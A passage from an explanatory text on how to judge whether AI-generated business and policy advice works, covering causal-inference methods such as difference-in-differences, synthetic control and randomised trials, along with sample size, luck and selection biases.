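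Another repair, *difference-in-differences*, can handle hidden characteristics as long as their influence doesn't change. The evaluator measures how much each group changed from before the advice to after it, then subtracts the others' change from the followers' change. The followers in the example went from 8.4% to 6.4% and the others stayed at 3.6%, so the estimate is −2 − 0 = −2 percentage points, which is again correct. The evaluator needed to know that the gap between the groups would have stayed the same without the advice, but not which firms were well run.

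That assumption often fails. Suppose a boom arrives in the year of the reorganisation and adds 5 points to the growth of well-run firms and nothing to that of badly run ones. The followers' growth now rises from 8.4% to 10.4%, since four fifths of them are well run, and the others' growth rises from 3.6% to 4.6%. The estimated effect is 2 − 1 = +1 point, so the harmful advice looks helpful again.

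The timing of requests for advice causes a similar error. A firm that normally grows by 5% a year grows by only 1% in a bad year, asks an AI system what to do, follows useless advice and returns to 5%. Compared with firms that had no bad year, its growth seems to have improved by 4 percentage points because of the advice. Labour economists call the equivalent pattern in job training the Ashenfelter dip, after Orley Ashenfelter. Trainees' earnings tend to fall shortly before they enrol, and would have partly recovered without any training.

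### LaLonde's test

Each repair depends on an assumption about how people or firms would have fared without the advice, which nobody observed. *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) tested how well such repairs work in practice. The economist Robert LaLonde compared the estimates researchers would have got without a randomised trial with the result of an actual trial, which he could trust.

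The trial was the National Supported Work Demonstration. In the mid-1970s it gave paid work and counselling for 9 to 18 months to Americans with very poor job prospects, including women on welfare, former drug addicts and former offenders. Administrators at ten sites randomly assigned qualified applicants to the programme or to a control group. The programme raised women's 1979 earnings by $851 and men's 1978 earnings by $886, in 1982 dollars.

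LaLonde then set the control group aside, as if there had been no trial. He drew comparison groups from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS), and applied the standard methods of the time. The table shows some of his estimates for men, using the two largest comparison groups.

| Method | PSID comparison group | CPS comparison group |
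|---|---|---|
| Raw difference in 1978 earnings | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Adjusted for age, schooling and race | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| Difference-in-differences | +$425 | +$1,714 |
| Adjusted for all observed characteristics, including 1975 earnings | −$1,228 | −$805 |
| Randomised trial | +$886 | +$886 |

Most of these estimates would have led a minister to scrap a programme that worked. The raw differences are large because the men in the surveys had ordinary jobs. The PSID men earned about $19,000 in 1975, and the trainees about $3,000. Adjustment removes most of this gap, but the rest is larger than the programme's effect.

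Difference-in-differences comes closest to the trial's result, but LaLonde thought a careful researcher would have rejected it. The trainees were younger than the men in the surveys and their earnings had dipped before the programme, so he expected their earnings to grow faster anyway. When he allowed for age, the two estimates fell to −$749 and +$195.

Researchers can try to spot bad estimates with a *placebo test*, which applies the method to an outcome that the programme cannot have affected. For one group of women, adjusting for age, schooling and race gave an effect of $870, only $19 from the true figure. But the same method found a gap of about $1,500 in 1975, before anyone was trained, so a researcher who ran the test would have rejected an estimate that happened to be right.

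The opposite case is more worrying. LaLonde picked out 118 women in the PSID who had been on welfare in 1975 and had no job when surveyed in 1976. They earned $937 in 1975, close to the trainees' $895. Every check he could run on the earlier data suggested that this was a good comparison group, and the different methods gave similar estimates of the effect, about $3,000, which was roughly 3.5 times the true figure. Between 1975 and 1979, earnings rose by $2,942 in the trial's control group but by only $665 among the 118 women. The women in the control group had applied for the programme, so they were probably keener or freer to work than the women in the survey, a difference that past earnings don't show.

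LaLonde's conclusion that such evaluations "may contain large and unknown biases" started a long debate, which *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews. In 1989 James Heckman and Joseph Hotz argued that statistical tests could rule out the worst methods, but many methods passed the tests, with no clear way to choose between them. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba used propensity scores on only the men with two years of earlier earnings data, and came close to the trial's result. They credited their success to discarding everyone in the surveys who didn't resemble the trainees. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd later found that matching did much worse on LaLonde's original sample.

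Imbens and Xu reran the comparison with ten methods, several of which use machine learning. On Dehejia and Wahba's subset, most methods came close to the trial's estimate of $1,794 when they used the CPS comparison group, even though the raw difference was −$8,497. With the PSID group, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. After Imbens and Xu restricted the PSID data to comparable people, the methods agreed more closely, but they all estimated a negative effect, while the trial's corresponding estimate was $306. The samples were too small to show that this difference was more than chance.

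The placebo tests failed too. With every method, the programme appeared to have sharply lowered earnings in 1975, before it could have had any effect. Imbens and Xu warn that the good results with the CPS group may have given researchers false confidence. Better methods can make two groups look alike in everything on record, so that the answers depend less on the choice of method, but the methods can still all give similar wrong answers.

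They also estimated effects for people with particular characteristics, which matter more to an operator who wants to know about one firm and not an average. These estimates were much further off than the estimate of the average effect. They ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the trial data, but from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the CPS group, where over a quarter of trainees appeared to have lost from a programme that had harmed few of them.

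Evaluations without a trial can succeed when researchers understand why some people received the treatment and have a long record of earlier outcomes. Imbens and Xu's example is a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, which had earnings data for the six years before the win and passed the placebo tests. Similarly, an operator that records why it followed or rejected each AI recommendation makes a later evaluation more credible. For example, if a ministry records that it follows advice whenever its budget allows, an evaluator can compare years with similar budgets.

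### A substitute California

Both repairs so far need many followers. For a single region or firm, researchers can build a comparison out of several others, a method known as *synthetic control*. Suppose the grocery chain earned 50 million a year before it started home delivery. Two other chains, which cut prices instead, earned 40 million and 65 million. A mixture of 60% of the former and 40% of the latter earned

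0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 65 = 50,

the same as the grocery chain. If the two chains earn 50 million and 80 million in year five, the mixture earns 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 80 = 62. The grocery chain earned 60, so the estimated effect of choosing delivery over price cuts is −2 million.

A real application matches many years and several characteristics. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller used the method in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (2010) to estimate the effect of Proposition 99, a tobacco law that California voters passed in 1988. The law raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. Per-person cigarette sales fell sharply afterwards, but they had been falling in California since the late 1970s, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the law's effect. The rest of the United States was also a poor comparison because Californians already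 smoked less. In 1988, sales were 90 packs per person in California and an average of 114 in the other states they studied.

Abadie and colleagues began with 38 states that had only modest tax rises and no tobacco control programme comparable to California's. They used a computer to find the weighted average of these states, with no negative weights, that best matched California's past cigarette sales and other characteristics such as cigarette prices and beer consumption. Only Colorado, Connecticut, Montana, Nevada and Utah received any weight. In 1988 this weighted average, the "synthetic California", sold 91.6 packs per person, compared with 90.1 in the real one. By 2000 the real California sold about 26 packs fewer per person than the synthetic one, and they took this gap as the effect of California's tobacco control law.

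They justify the method with a model of what would happen in state i in year t without the law:

Y(0) = δ_t + θ_t Z_i + λ_t μ_i + ε_it.

δ_t is whatever affects all states equally in year t, Z_i is the state's observed characteristics, μ_i is its hidden ones, and ε_it is noise. θ_t and λ_t give the influence of the observed and hidden characteristics in each year. Difference-in-differences is the special case where λ_t never changes. If λ_t changes, a mixture of states with the wrong hidden characteristics will drift away from California in some years. So a mixture that stays close to California for a long time probably has roughly the right hidden characteristics.

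This argument needs a long record. Abadie and colleagues had 19 years of data from before the law. A chain with four years of comparable accounts could easily find a mixture that fits its past by chance. The method also assumes that a mixture can match the case under study. No weighted average of other grocers can reproduce the profits of the most profitable grocer in the country. Abadie and colleagues advise against using the method when the fit is poor.

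To judge whether a gap of 26 packs could be due to chance, they also ran the analysis on each of the other states as if it had passed the law, and found that California's gap was unusually large. This test is sensible, but it can show less when there are few comparison units. If the law had no effect and each of the 39 states was equally likely to have the largest gap, California would have it one time in 39. With only four rival grocers for comparison, the grocery chain would have the largest gap by chance one time in five.

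### One acquisition, one reform

Unlike the grocery chain, a company that asks an AI system whether to buy a competitor gets a quick outside judgment, because investors revalue the company on the day it announces the purchase. An *event study* measures this by comparing the share price's movement with what the rest of the market's movement would predict. If the acquiring company's shares usually move in line with the market, but rise by 4% on a day when the market rises by 1%, the abnormal return is 3 percentage points. For a company worth 10 billion, that means investors have added about 300 million to its value.

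This figure includes a comparison with Y(0), since the old price reflected what investors expected of the company without the deal. But investors have seen no more of the deal's results than the directors have, so an event study is a kind of forecast. *Evidence on the Long-Run Effects of Mergers*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), gives further reasons for caution. Trading around a merger can push the price up or down for reasons unrelated to the deal's merits, and a bid can reveal information about the buyer. For example, an offer to pay in shares may suggest that the buyer's managers think its shares are overpriced.

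Waiting three years and comparing the buyer with firms that made no acquisition brings back selection bias, because firms that buy others differ from firms that don't. *Winning by Losing* (Malmendier, Moretti and Peters, 2018) uses a better comparison, between the winners and losers of close bidding contests, since the losers had also wanted to buy the target. The two groups had similar profitability, and their share returns tracked each other closely for 36 months before the merger. Over the three years after the merger, the losers outperformed the winners by 24%. An earlier version, from 2012, reports a gap of 14% in its international sample. The paper also found that announcement returns did not reveal the winners' poor performance, so a board that took a rise in its share price at the announcement as proof of good advice could have been misled.

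The finding is useful to a board deciding whether to raise its bid in a contest. It is less useful for most other acquisitions, where no second bidder exists, and less useful still for a decision that few firms have faced. It is also an average over many contests, some of which may have ended well for the winner. The comparison is with companies that bid and lost, so it doesn't show what happens to a company that never bids.

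Countries face the same shortage of comparable cases. Alberto Abadie had earlier used a mixture of two other Spanish regions to estimate how the Basque economy would have grown without terrorism. That worked because Spain has other regions that have long records and suffered much less from terrorism. To estimate the effect of a pension reform, a country needs other countries that resembled it for many years and did not reform, and nothing else important can have happened to any of them at the same time. If it has to choose between two reforms, as our labour ministry does, it needs countries that adopted the one it rejected.

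### Rivals who react

All these methods assume that one organisation's decision does not affect the others' outcomes, which statisticians call *no interference*. This is plausible for two farmers who try different fertilisers in distant fields, but not for competitors.

Suppose six grocery chains share a city. Home delivery costs a chain 4 million a year and draws 2 million of profit a year from each chain that doesn't offer it. If only one chain delivers, it gains 5 × 2 − 4 = 6 million a year, and each of the others loses 2 million. That chain does 8 million better than each rival, so comparing it with them overstates its gain by the 2 million that each of them lost.

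| Chains that deliver | Change in profit for each deliverer | Change for each of the others | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 million | −2 million | +8 million |
| 3 | +2 million | −6 million | +8 million |
| 5 | −2 million | −10 million | +8 million |
| 6 | −4 million | none left | no comparison |

The apparent effect is +8 million however many chains deliver, although the city's grocers as a group lose 4 million for every chain that joins. An evaluator who studied the city with five deliverers would report a great success, even though all six chains were earning less than before. Each chain was still right to follow the advice, because it is 6 million better off with delivery than without it, whatever the others do. The effect of home delivery here depends on how many rivals deliver and on whether we ask about one chain or all of them.

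AI makes the cases in the last rows of the table more likely. Six chains that hire six consultants may get six different plans. If they all use the same AI system, or different systems that tend to give similar advice, they may all buy vans in the same year. An estimate that one chain will gain 6 million may be right if only that chain gets the advice but wrong once the others get it too, just as a published forecast can change what it predicts.

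The California study shows how copying a policy can leave fewer states to compare it with. Massachusetts, Arizona, Oregon and Florida introduced their own tobacco programmes during the 1990s, so Abadie and colleagues had to leave them out, along with seven states that had raised cigarette taxes steeply. They ended the study in 2000 because so many states were acting against smoking by then. Tobacco companies also reacted to the law by increasing their promotional spending in California. If they took that money from promotions in the five states of the mixture, people there may have smoked less, and the study would understate the law's effect.

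A public programme can also affect the people it is compared against. Suppose a town has 1,000 jobseekers and 550 vacancies, and the ministry trains 500 of the jobseekers. Afterwards, 300 of the trained jobseekers find work, as do 250 of the others. Training appears to raise employment by 10 percentage points, but if employers would have filled the 550 vacancies anyway, it has only changed who got the jobs.

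### What theory and comparison of cases can settle

A board without a good comparison group can still learn a lot about causes by combining theory, evidence about each step of a mechanism, and comparisons of cases. This can sometimes rule out a strategy altogether. Suppose an average home-delivery order is worth 60, the chain keeps 15 of that after paying for the goods, and picking and delivering the order costs 18. The chain loses 3 on the average order, so more orders mean larger losses. The directors can measure these costs in a few weeks of test deliveries, without knowing anything about Y(0).

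Even this argument is incomplete, because delivery might be profitable overall, despite the loss on each order, if it keeps customers who would otherwise take their whole weekly shop to the discounter. How many would leave without delivery is again a question about Y(0), but a much smaller one than the board's original question.

Evidence about the mechanism can help with that smaller question. The AI system's advice is based on the assumption that customers leave because shopping is inconvenient. If the chain's loyalty-card records show that most of the lost customers lived beside a new discount shop and bought mainly the cheapest products, price is the more likely reason. Such evidence favours one explanation only if it is more probable under that explanation than under the other. If the directors thought the two explanations equally likely, and this pattern is three times as likely when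 price is the cause, they should now put the chance that price is the cause at 75%. That is useful to know before buying a van, but there is still a 25% chance that inconvenience is the cause.

Changes in a policy's strength over time can provide evidence of its effect even when only one place adopts it. California diverted part of the tobacco money to medical services in 1991, and in 1992 the governor halted the media campaign, which later returned with a smaller budget. Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz, in a study cited by Abadie and colleagues, estimated that the law sped up the decline in smoking by 2.72 packs per person a year up to 1992 and by only 0.67 packs a year from 1993 to 1997. If smoking had been falling faster only because Californians were becoming more health-conscious, the decline would have had no obvious reason to slow just after the cuts. But the people who found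 it easiest to quit may have done so first, which would produce the same slowdown.

Theory is weakest at predicting the size of effects. A board can use it to see that a merger will save duplicated costs and also disrupt both companies, but it can rarely use theory to work out which effect will be larger. Theory has also been unreliable in explaining which mergers fail. In their 2012 version, Malmendier and colleagues found that characteristics researchers commonly associate with poor results, such as the buyer's size or payment in shares, did not explain why the winners did worse. Cash deals did badly, and the buyers' debts rose after the merger. A board that had avoided share deals because of the older theory would have had little protection. Theory and case evidence are therefore better for rejecting poor strategies than for ranking two reasonable ones, and the recommendations that operators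 find hardest to judge mostly involve choosing between reasonable strategies.

A language model can write equally convincing mechanisms for delivery and for price cuts, so the mechanism it gives with its recommendation is weak evidence unless it predicts something that the rival explanation does not. The grocery chain could ask the AI system for such a prediction before checking the chain's records. For instance, if customers are leaving for convenience, those who live far from any discount shop should be leaving about as fast as those who live next to one. If only the neighbours of discount shops are leaving, the directors have good reason to doubt the advice.

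## Luck, small samples and the advice that is never tried

Suppose the problems described so far were solved, and someone could mark every strategic decision right or wrong by whether the recommended option did better or worse than the alternative. An operator could then compare how often an AI system's advice was right with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. But luck can hide the difference between good and poor advisers, and telling them apart takes more decisions than most operators ever make.

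### How many decisions it takes to recognise a good adviser

Statisticians usually design such a test to meet two conditions. A coin should have only a 5% chance of looking different from a coin (the significance level), and an adviser who really is better should have an 80% chance of showing up as better (the power). If the adviser's true hit rate is p, the rate observed over n decisions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly how far it tends to stray from p. To meet both conditions, the gap between p and 0.5 must be as wide as 1.96 of the coin's standard errors plus 0.84 of the adviser's. These two multipliers come from the normal distribution. Solving for n gives

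n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)².

For an adviser who is right 60% of the time, the numerator is (0.980 + 0.412)² = 1.94 and the denominator is 0.1² = 0.01, so n is about 194.

| True hit rate | Decisions needed | Ministry with 12 decisions a year | Grocery chain with one every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 65 years | 1,566 years |
| 60% | 194 | 16 years | 388 years |
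| 70% | 47 | 4 years | 94 years |
| 80% | 20 | under 2 years | 40 years |

The ministry would also have to wait for the last results and keep the same AI system throughout. Only an adviser that does far better than a coin flip can be identified quickly. Halving an adviser's advantage, from 10 percentage points to 5, quadruples the number of decisions needed to detect it.

Choosing between two advisers takes even longer. An operator would need about 1,530 scored decisions from each to find out that one with a 60% hit rate is better than one with 55%.

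A year's worth of decisions, here 12, shows very little about an adviser's skill. An adviser who flipped a coin would get at least 8 right 19% of the time, and one who is right 60% of the time in the long run would get 6 or fewer right 33% of the time. If a magazine ranked 100 advisers who were all guessing, there would be an 86% chance that at least one had got 10 or more right.

Hit rates also leave out how much each decision gains or loses. An adviser with nine recommendations that each earn a firm 1 million and one that loses it 20 million has a hit rate of 90%, but has cost the firm 11 million overall. The operator could measure the size of each effect instead, but that takes about as many decisions. Suppose the advice adds 2 percentage points to growth on average, and luck moves the result of each decision by a standard deviation of 10 points. Detecting that effect at the 5% significance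 level with 80% power takes (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10/2)² = 196 decisions.

Fund managers come closer to this ideal than most advisers, because anyone can compare their results with those of other funds every year. The index company S&P Dow Jones Indices does this, and the journalist Sam Ro reported its results for the five years to 2024. Of the US equity funds that were in the top half in the first year, 4.21% stayed there for the next four. If each fund's position had depended on a coin toss every year, about 6.25% would have stayed. Five years is a short and possibly unusual period, but a client who picked a fund for its good first year would have gained no lasting advantage.

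### One decision, judged by how it ended

Boards can't wait for 194 decisions, so they tend to judge advice by the result they have. In a 2004 article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the management scholar Jerker Denrell says people call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly, even when the behaviour was essentially the same. Psychologists call this outcome bias.

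Suppose home delivery has a 70% chance of earning the grocery chain 15 million more than price cuts and a 30% chance of earning it 20 million less. The advice to deliver is sound, because the expected gain is 0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 20 = 4.5 million. But if delivery earns less, the directors will probably blame the adviser.

A single result gives some information about an adviser's skill. If the directors think their AI system is equally likely to have a 50% or a 60% hit rate, one success should raise the probability they give to the 60% rate from 50% to 55%, and one failure should lower it to 44%. These changes are too small to justify sacking or celebrating an adviser after one decision.

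The directors can learn more from a failure by asking why it happened. If delivery failed because fuel prices doubled, the advice may still have been good. If it failed because the plan left out the cost of warehouses, the reasoning was poor, and would have been just as poor if a rival's bankruptcy had rescued the plan. To tell these cases apart, the directors need a record of what they and the AI system expected at the time.

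### How long a firm must excel

Researchers have studied the same problem in firms, which have long public records of results. In *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012) used data on US companies from 1965 to 2008 to build a benchmark for how many firms would look excellent for years if each year's position depended only on the previous year's position and chance.

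Ivey Business Journal's *Where have you gone Joe DiMaggio* explains how an earlier version of the method worked:

1. Rank every company on a US exchange in each year from 1966 to 2006 by return on assets (profit relative to what the company owns), after allowing for influences such as industry and size, and divide the ranking into tenths.
2. Count how often firms moved from each tenth to every other tenth a year later.
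3. Give each of more than 17,000 firms a ten-sided die loaded with these frequencies, and roll it once for every year the firm was in the data.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often chance alone produces a record as good as a real firm's.

Chance alone can keep a firm on top for years, because its odds each year depend on where it already stands. A firm in the top tenth had a 49% chance of still being there a year later, so at those odds about 6% of top firms would stay for four more years in a row. If each year were independent of the last, only one in 10,000 would.

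A firm with ten years of data needs four years in the top tenth before the chance of getting such a record by luck falls below 10%. But thousands of firms have records, and if 1,000 ordinary firms each have a 10% chance of passing, about 100 will. To keep the chance of a false positive among all these firms below 10%, a firm with ten years of data has to be in the top tenth in all ten. A firm present for all 41 years needs 15 years in the top tenth, and the drug company Merck had 22. The same article tested 228 companies that 11 popular management books had presented as examples of success. Only 30 passed the stricter standard, and none came from the bestseller *Good to Great*.

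The 2012 paper found more sustained high performers than chance would produce, so luck does not explain everything. *Lucky or Good?* (2010), a blog post about a conference version of the research, reports that of 865 firms with at least 11 years of data, 45 had been in the top tenth five times or more, while the simulations predicted about 37. Perhaps eight of the 45 owed their place to something other than chance, but an observer can't tell from these figures which eight.

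This benchmark may be too strict because it takes its odds from real firms. If some firms stay on top because they are well managed, their persistence raises the simulated odds of staying on top, and part of their skill then looks like luck.

A different method gives a similar answer. Polson and Scott (2010), in *Good, great, or lucky?*, compared 53,038 companies in 93 countries with their peers, and tested the 37,014 that had at least five years of data. If each year counted as independent evidence, 1,076 firms had a better than 90% chance of being truly different from their peers. But good years tend to follow good years even without skill, so Polson and Scott replaced each firm's n years with a smaller effective number,

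n × (1 − φ)/(1 + φ),

where φ is the correlation between one year's result and the next. With φ = 0.5, ten years of results carry as much information as 3.3 independent ones. After this correction, 262 firms remained, about 0.5% of all those in the data. Only 9 of 209 firms from popular business books were among the clear outperformers.

*Benchmarking Historical Corporate Performance* (Scott, 2009) gave the US grocery chain Publix a better than 95% chance of having systematically outperformed its peers, but put Whole Foods below 50%. Whole Foods' results varied much more from year to year, which makes a real advantage harder to detect, so the low figure does not show that it was an ordinary company. *Sustained competitive advantage* (Wiggins and Ruefli, 2002) found that only a very small minority of 6,772 firms studied over 25 years outperformed the rest, and rarely for long.

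Denrell, Fang and Liu (2015), in *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, go further and argue that random variation should count as an explanation in its own right. One of their examples is the random walk, a running total of chance gains and losses. Suppose two equally well-run grocery chains start level, and each year's luck adds to or subtracts from one chain's lead over the other. The most likely result after ten years is that one chain has led in every year, which happens about 35% of the time. You might expect the lead to change hands and each chain to be ahead about half the time, but an even split of five years each happens only 6% of the time. Luck doesn't average out here because each year's lead starts from where the previous year's ended.

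Denrell and his colleagues write that randomness often reflects what people don't know, and they don't claim that events have no causes. The leading grocer in the example may have gained its lead from a cheap lease or a flood at a rival's warehouse, and may now have more money and better shops. But that would be no reason to copy its strategy or to trust whoever recommended it. In *Top performance and strategic opportunities*, Denrell cites the 2012 study as support because a random-walk model fitted that study's profitability data better than models in which each firm has its own fixed average.

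### Lessons from the firms that are left

Operators also look to other firms' experience for evidence of good strategy, but they mostly see firms that survived. Suppose 100 firms follow a cautious strategy and each earns zero. Another 100 follow a bold strategy, and half gain 10 million each while the other half lose 10 million each and go bankrupt. Both strategies average zero. An analyst who collects data only on the surviving firms finds 100 cautious firms that earned nothing and 50 bold firms that earned 10 million each, and concludes that the bold strategy earns more on average.

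Denrell and colleagues give the general rule, which comes from a 2003 paper by Denrell. If only firms with results above some threshold survive, the survivors' average result rises with the variability of the strategy, even when the strategy adds nothing on average. A strategy that depends more on luck will therefore look better among the surviving firms.

An AI system that learned about business from books, case studies and news reports is likely to inherit this gap, because those sources cover successes more than failures. If the grocery chain asks it how home delivery has worked for others, the answer may leave out grocers that bought vans and closed. Including the failures would remove this bias, but Denrell conceded to the Stanford Graduate School of Business that the true causes of success would remain hard to find, because performance data have too many variables and too much randomness.

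### One bad result and no second try

Operators' own experience can also mislead them, because they often abandon an approach after a bad first result. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too.

Suppose 1,000 organisations each try a new kind of advice that pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, so that it is worth 0 on average. Each organisation estimates its value from the average of its own results. After the first try, 500 have lost, and they give up with an estimate of −1. The other 500 try once more, and half of them win again and estimate +1, while the other half lose and estimate 0. The average estimate across all the organisations is

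(500 × (−1) + 250 × 1 + 250 × 0)/1,000 = −0.25.

None of the organisations has made an arithmetic error. Those that were lucky at first learn from later results that the advice is worth less than they thought, but those that were unlucky stop before they collect the results that would correct them. If each organisation stops only when its own average turns negative, the average estimate across all organisations falls to −0.33 after a third round and eventually approaches −0.57. Yet the 500 organisations still using the advice after two rounds rate it at +0.5 on average. Current users of an AI system would therefore overrate it in a survey, while everyone who had ever tried it would, on average, underrate it.

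Denrell and March offer the effect as another explanation for behaviour that researchers usually attribute to risk aversion or resistance to change. Organisations keep an option that always returns 0 because it never disappoints them. If another option has the same average but variable results, they drop it after a bad start, so they look cautious even though none of them minds risk.

Organisations can underestimate advice even if they don't give up on it entirely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who choose an option less often after bad results. If those who lose the first time try the advice once more and those who win try it three more times, the first group's average estimate is −0.5 and the second group's is +0.25. The overall average is −0.125, still below the true value of 0.

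Late results partly protect an operator from this, since the ministry will have 48 decisions under way before it hears of the first failure. An early indicator removes that protection. If the ministry judges vocational training by early employment figures, it may drop the programme and never see any later gains.

### The advice that nobody follows

Operators see the results only of the option they chose, so they can discover that they followed bad advice but never learn whether the advice they rejected was good. Banks likewise never learn whether the loan applicants they turned down would have repaid.

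A record of the advice that was followed can't separate the quality of the AI system from the judgement of the people who filter its advice. Suppose an AI system makes 100 recommendations to a ministry, which follows 50 of them, and 35 of those turn out to be right. Perhaps the ministry's officials are shrewd, and only 10 of the 50 recommendations they rejected would have been right. The AI system's hit rate is then 45%, and the officials' choices raise it to 70% for the advice they follow. Or perhaps the officials choose no better than at random, and 35 of the rejected recommendations would have been right too. The AI system's hit rate is then 70%, and the officials have turned down 35 good recommendations without improving it. The ministry's records are identical in both cases, but in the first it should keep its officials' veto and in the second it should use the veto less.

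An unbiased AI system can look biased if a company follows only some of its advice. Suppose a grocery chain is considering 20 projects that would each cost 8 million and bring in 10 million. The AI system forecasts 15 million for half of them and 5 million for the other half, so its forecasts are right on average. The chain approves the ten with high forecasts, receives 10 million from each, and concludes that the AI system is too optimistic. It never learns that the ten projects it rejected would also have brought in 10 million each, for a total profit of 20 million. Denrell and colleagues cite the same mechanism to explain why entrepreneurs seem overconfident. People who underestimate demand are unlikely to enter the market, so researchers who study only those who entered will mostly find overestimates.

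If the chain then lowers every later forecast by a third to correct for the supposed optimism, it will also reject projects of this kind that the AI system forecasts at 8 to 12 million, and miss even more good ones. A rival may carry out a project the chain rejected, but the rival is a different firm, so comparing the two brings back selection bias.

### Pooling the results of many operators

One AI system may advise thousands of organisations, so pooling their decisions could get round the problem of small samples. Identifying a 55% hit rate requires 783 decisions, which one ministry making 12 a year would need 65 years to accumulate. If 100 ministries each made 12 decisions a year with the same AI system, they would reach 783 in eight months, though they would still have to wait four years for the results.

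Unfortunately, decisions based on the same AI system's advice are not independent. Suppose it assumes that interest rates will stay low and advises 1,000 firms to borrow and expand. If rates rise, all 1,000 recommendations may fail, but the evaluator has learned about only one mistake. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of any two decisions. Then n decisions carry as much information as

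n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, the 1,200 decisions are worth about 92. With 0.05, they are worth about 20. Adding more operators hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. To obtain the equivalent of 194 independent decisions, the correlation has to be below about 0.005, however many operators take part. Spreading the decisions over many years would help more than adding operators, because interest rates, elections and fuel prices change in the meantime, but that brings back the long wait.

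The cases also differ. An overall hit rate of 60% could mean that an AI system is right 80% of the time about warehouses and 40% about pensions, and a ministry planning a pension reform needs the second figure. If the 1,200 decisions fall into 20 kinds of 60 each, no kind has enough decisions to identify a 60% hit rate, even if their outcomes are uncorrelated. Pooling similar kinds gives a larger sample, but someone has to judge which ones are similar enough.

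Operators may also report successes more readily than failures, and firms that went bankrupt after following the advice would report nothing. Suppose an AI system is right half the time, and operators report 60% of the successes but only 30% of the failures. Out of 1,200 decisions, the pool would contain 360 successes and 180 failures, and the system would appear to be right 67% of the time.

To pool results, a developer would need four things from each operator: the recommendation, whether the operator followed it, the outcome, and an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The developer's chat logs normally contain only the recommendation. The grocery chain would have to supply the rest, and it has little reason to send its year-five profits to a company that also advises the discounter.

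## Randomised trials of business and policy advice

Even when many operators pool their results, each still chooses whether to follow the advice. Researchers can remove that choice by running a randomised trial. They assign firms or people at random to receive the advice or join a control group, then compare the two groups' average results.

### What drawing lots fixes

In the earlier example of 100 firms, a reorganisation cut growth by 2 percentage points in every firm that carried it out, yet the followers grew faster than the others because most of them were well run. Suppose instead that a lottery picks 50 of the firms and all of them reorganise. It will pick about 25 well-run firms and 25 badly run ones, so the chosen firms grow by (25 × 8 + 25 × 0)/50 = 4% and the others by (25 × 10 + 25 × 2)/50 = 6%. The difference of −2 points is the true effect.

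A lottery makes selection bias zero on average because the draw doesn't depend on how well a firm is run or on any other characteristic, recorded or not, whereas matching requires the evaluator to assume that the records contain everything that matters.

Researchers can rarely force a firm to reorganise, so most trials randomise only the offer of advice. Suppose the 50 winners of the lottery receive the AI system's recommendation and, as before, four in five of the well-run firms follow it but only one in five of the badly run ones. The winners' average growth is then

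(20 × 8 + 5 × 10 + 5 × 0 + 20 × 2)/50 = 5%,

compared with 6% in the control group. The effect of the offer is −1 point. Half of the winners followed the advice, and if the offer did nothing to the rest, the effect on those who followed it is −1/0.5 = −2 points. Chetty and colleagues made a similar adjustment for the families who didn't use their housing vouchers. The division goes wrong if the offer also works in some other way, for example if reading the recommendation prompts a firm to drop a different project.

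Chance can still produce unequal groups. There is about a 7% probability that one of the two groups gets 30 or more of the well-run firms. If the winners were that group and all of them reorganised, they would grow by 4.8% and the others by 5.2%, and a harmful reorganisation would look almost harmless. But this error shrinks as the number of firms grows, which selection bias does not, and researchers can work out in advance how large it is likely to be. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of firms needed in each group is about

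15.7 × (σ/δ)²,

where δ is the effect and σ is the standard deviation of the firms' results. For advice that adds 2 points to growth when luck moves results by 10 points, each group needs 392 firms. That is 784 in all, four times the 196 decisions in the previous section, because the evaluator no longer knows Y(0) and has to estimate it from other firms that have luck of their own.

Assigning advice by lottery doesn't make the results arrive sooner, and a trial measures the effect only for the kind of firm that took part, under the conditions at the time.

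### Human consultants in India and Mexico

Trials of advice from people are older than trials of advice from AI systems, and some have long follow-ups. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) gave free consulting to textile plants in India and compared them with plants that didn't get it. According to *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, the experiment covered 28 plants at 17 firms around Mumbai. The firms averaged about 270 employees and $7.5 million in annual sales.

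Consultants from an international firm spent a month examining every plant in both groups, and gave each one an analysis of its performance and recommendations. For the next four months they worked only with the plants of the 11 treatment firms, spending about 15 days a month in each and helping managers introduce 38 standard practices, such as keeping the factory floor tidy, analysing quality defects every day and linking pay to performance. Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17% in the first year, and quality defects fell by about half. From the changes in quality, inventory and output, the researchers estimated that profits rose by about $325,000 per plant a year.

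Seventeen firms is far fewer than the 784 in the example above, but the firms were all in one industry in one area, the consultants measured every plant continuously, and the effect was large. For AI advice, the more important point is that the control plants also received a diagnosis and a list of recommendations. The 17% therefore measures the value of four months of help with carrying out the advice, beyond having it on paper. A chatbot's report looks more like what the control plants got than like that help.

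The advice was also well tried, since factories in the United States, Europe and Japan already followed these practices routinely. The trial shows that Indian textile firms gained from adopting them, but it is much weaker evidence of a consultant's ability to choose between two new markets.

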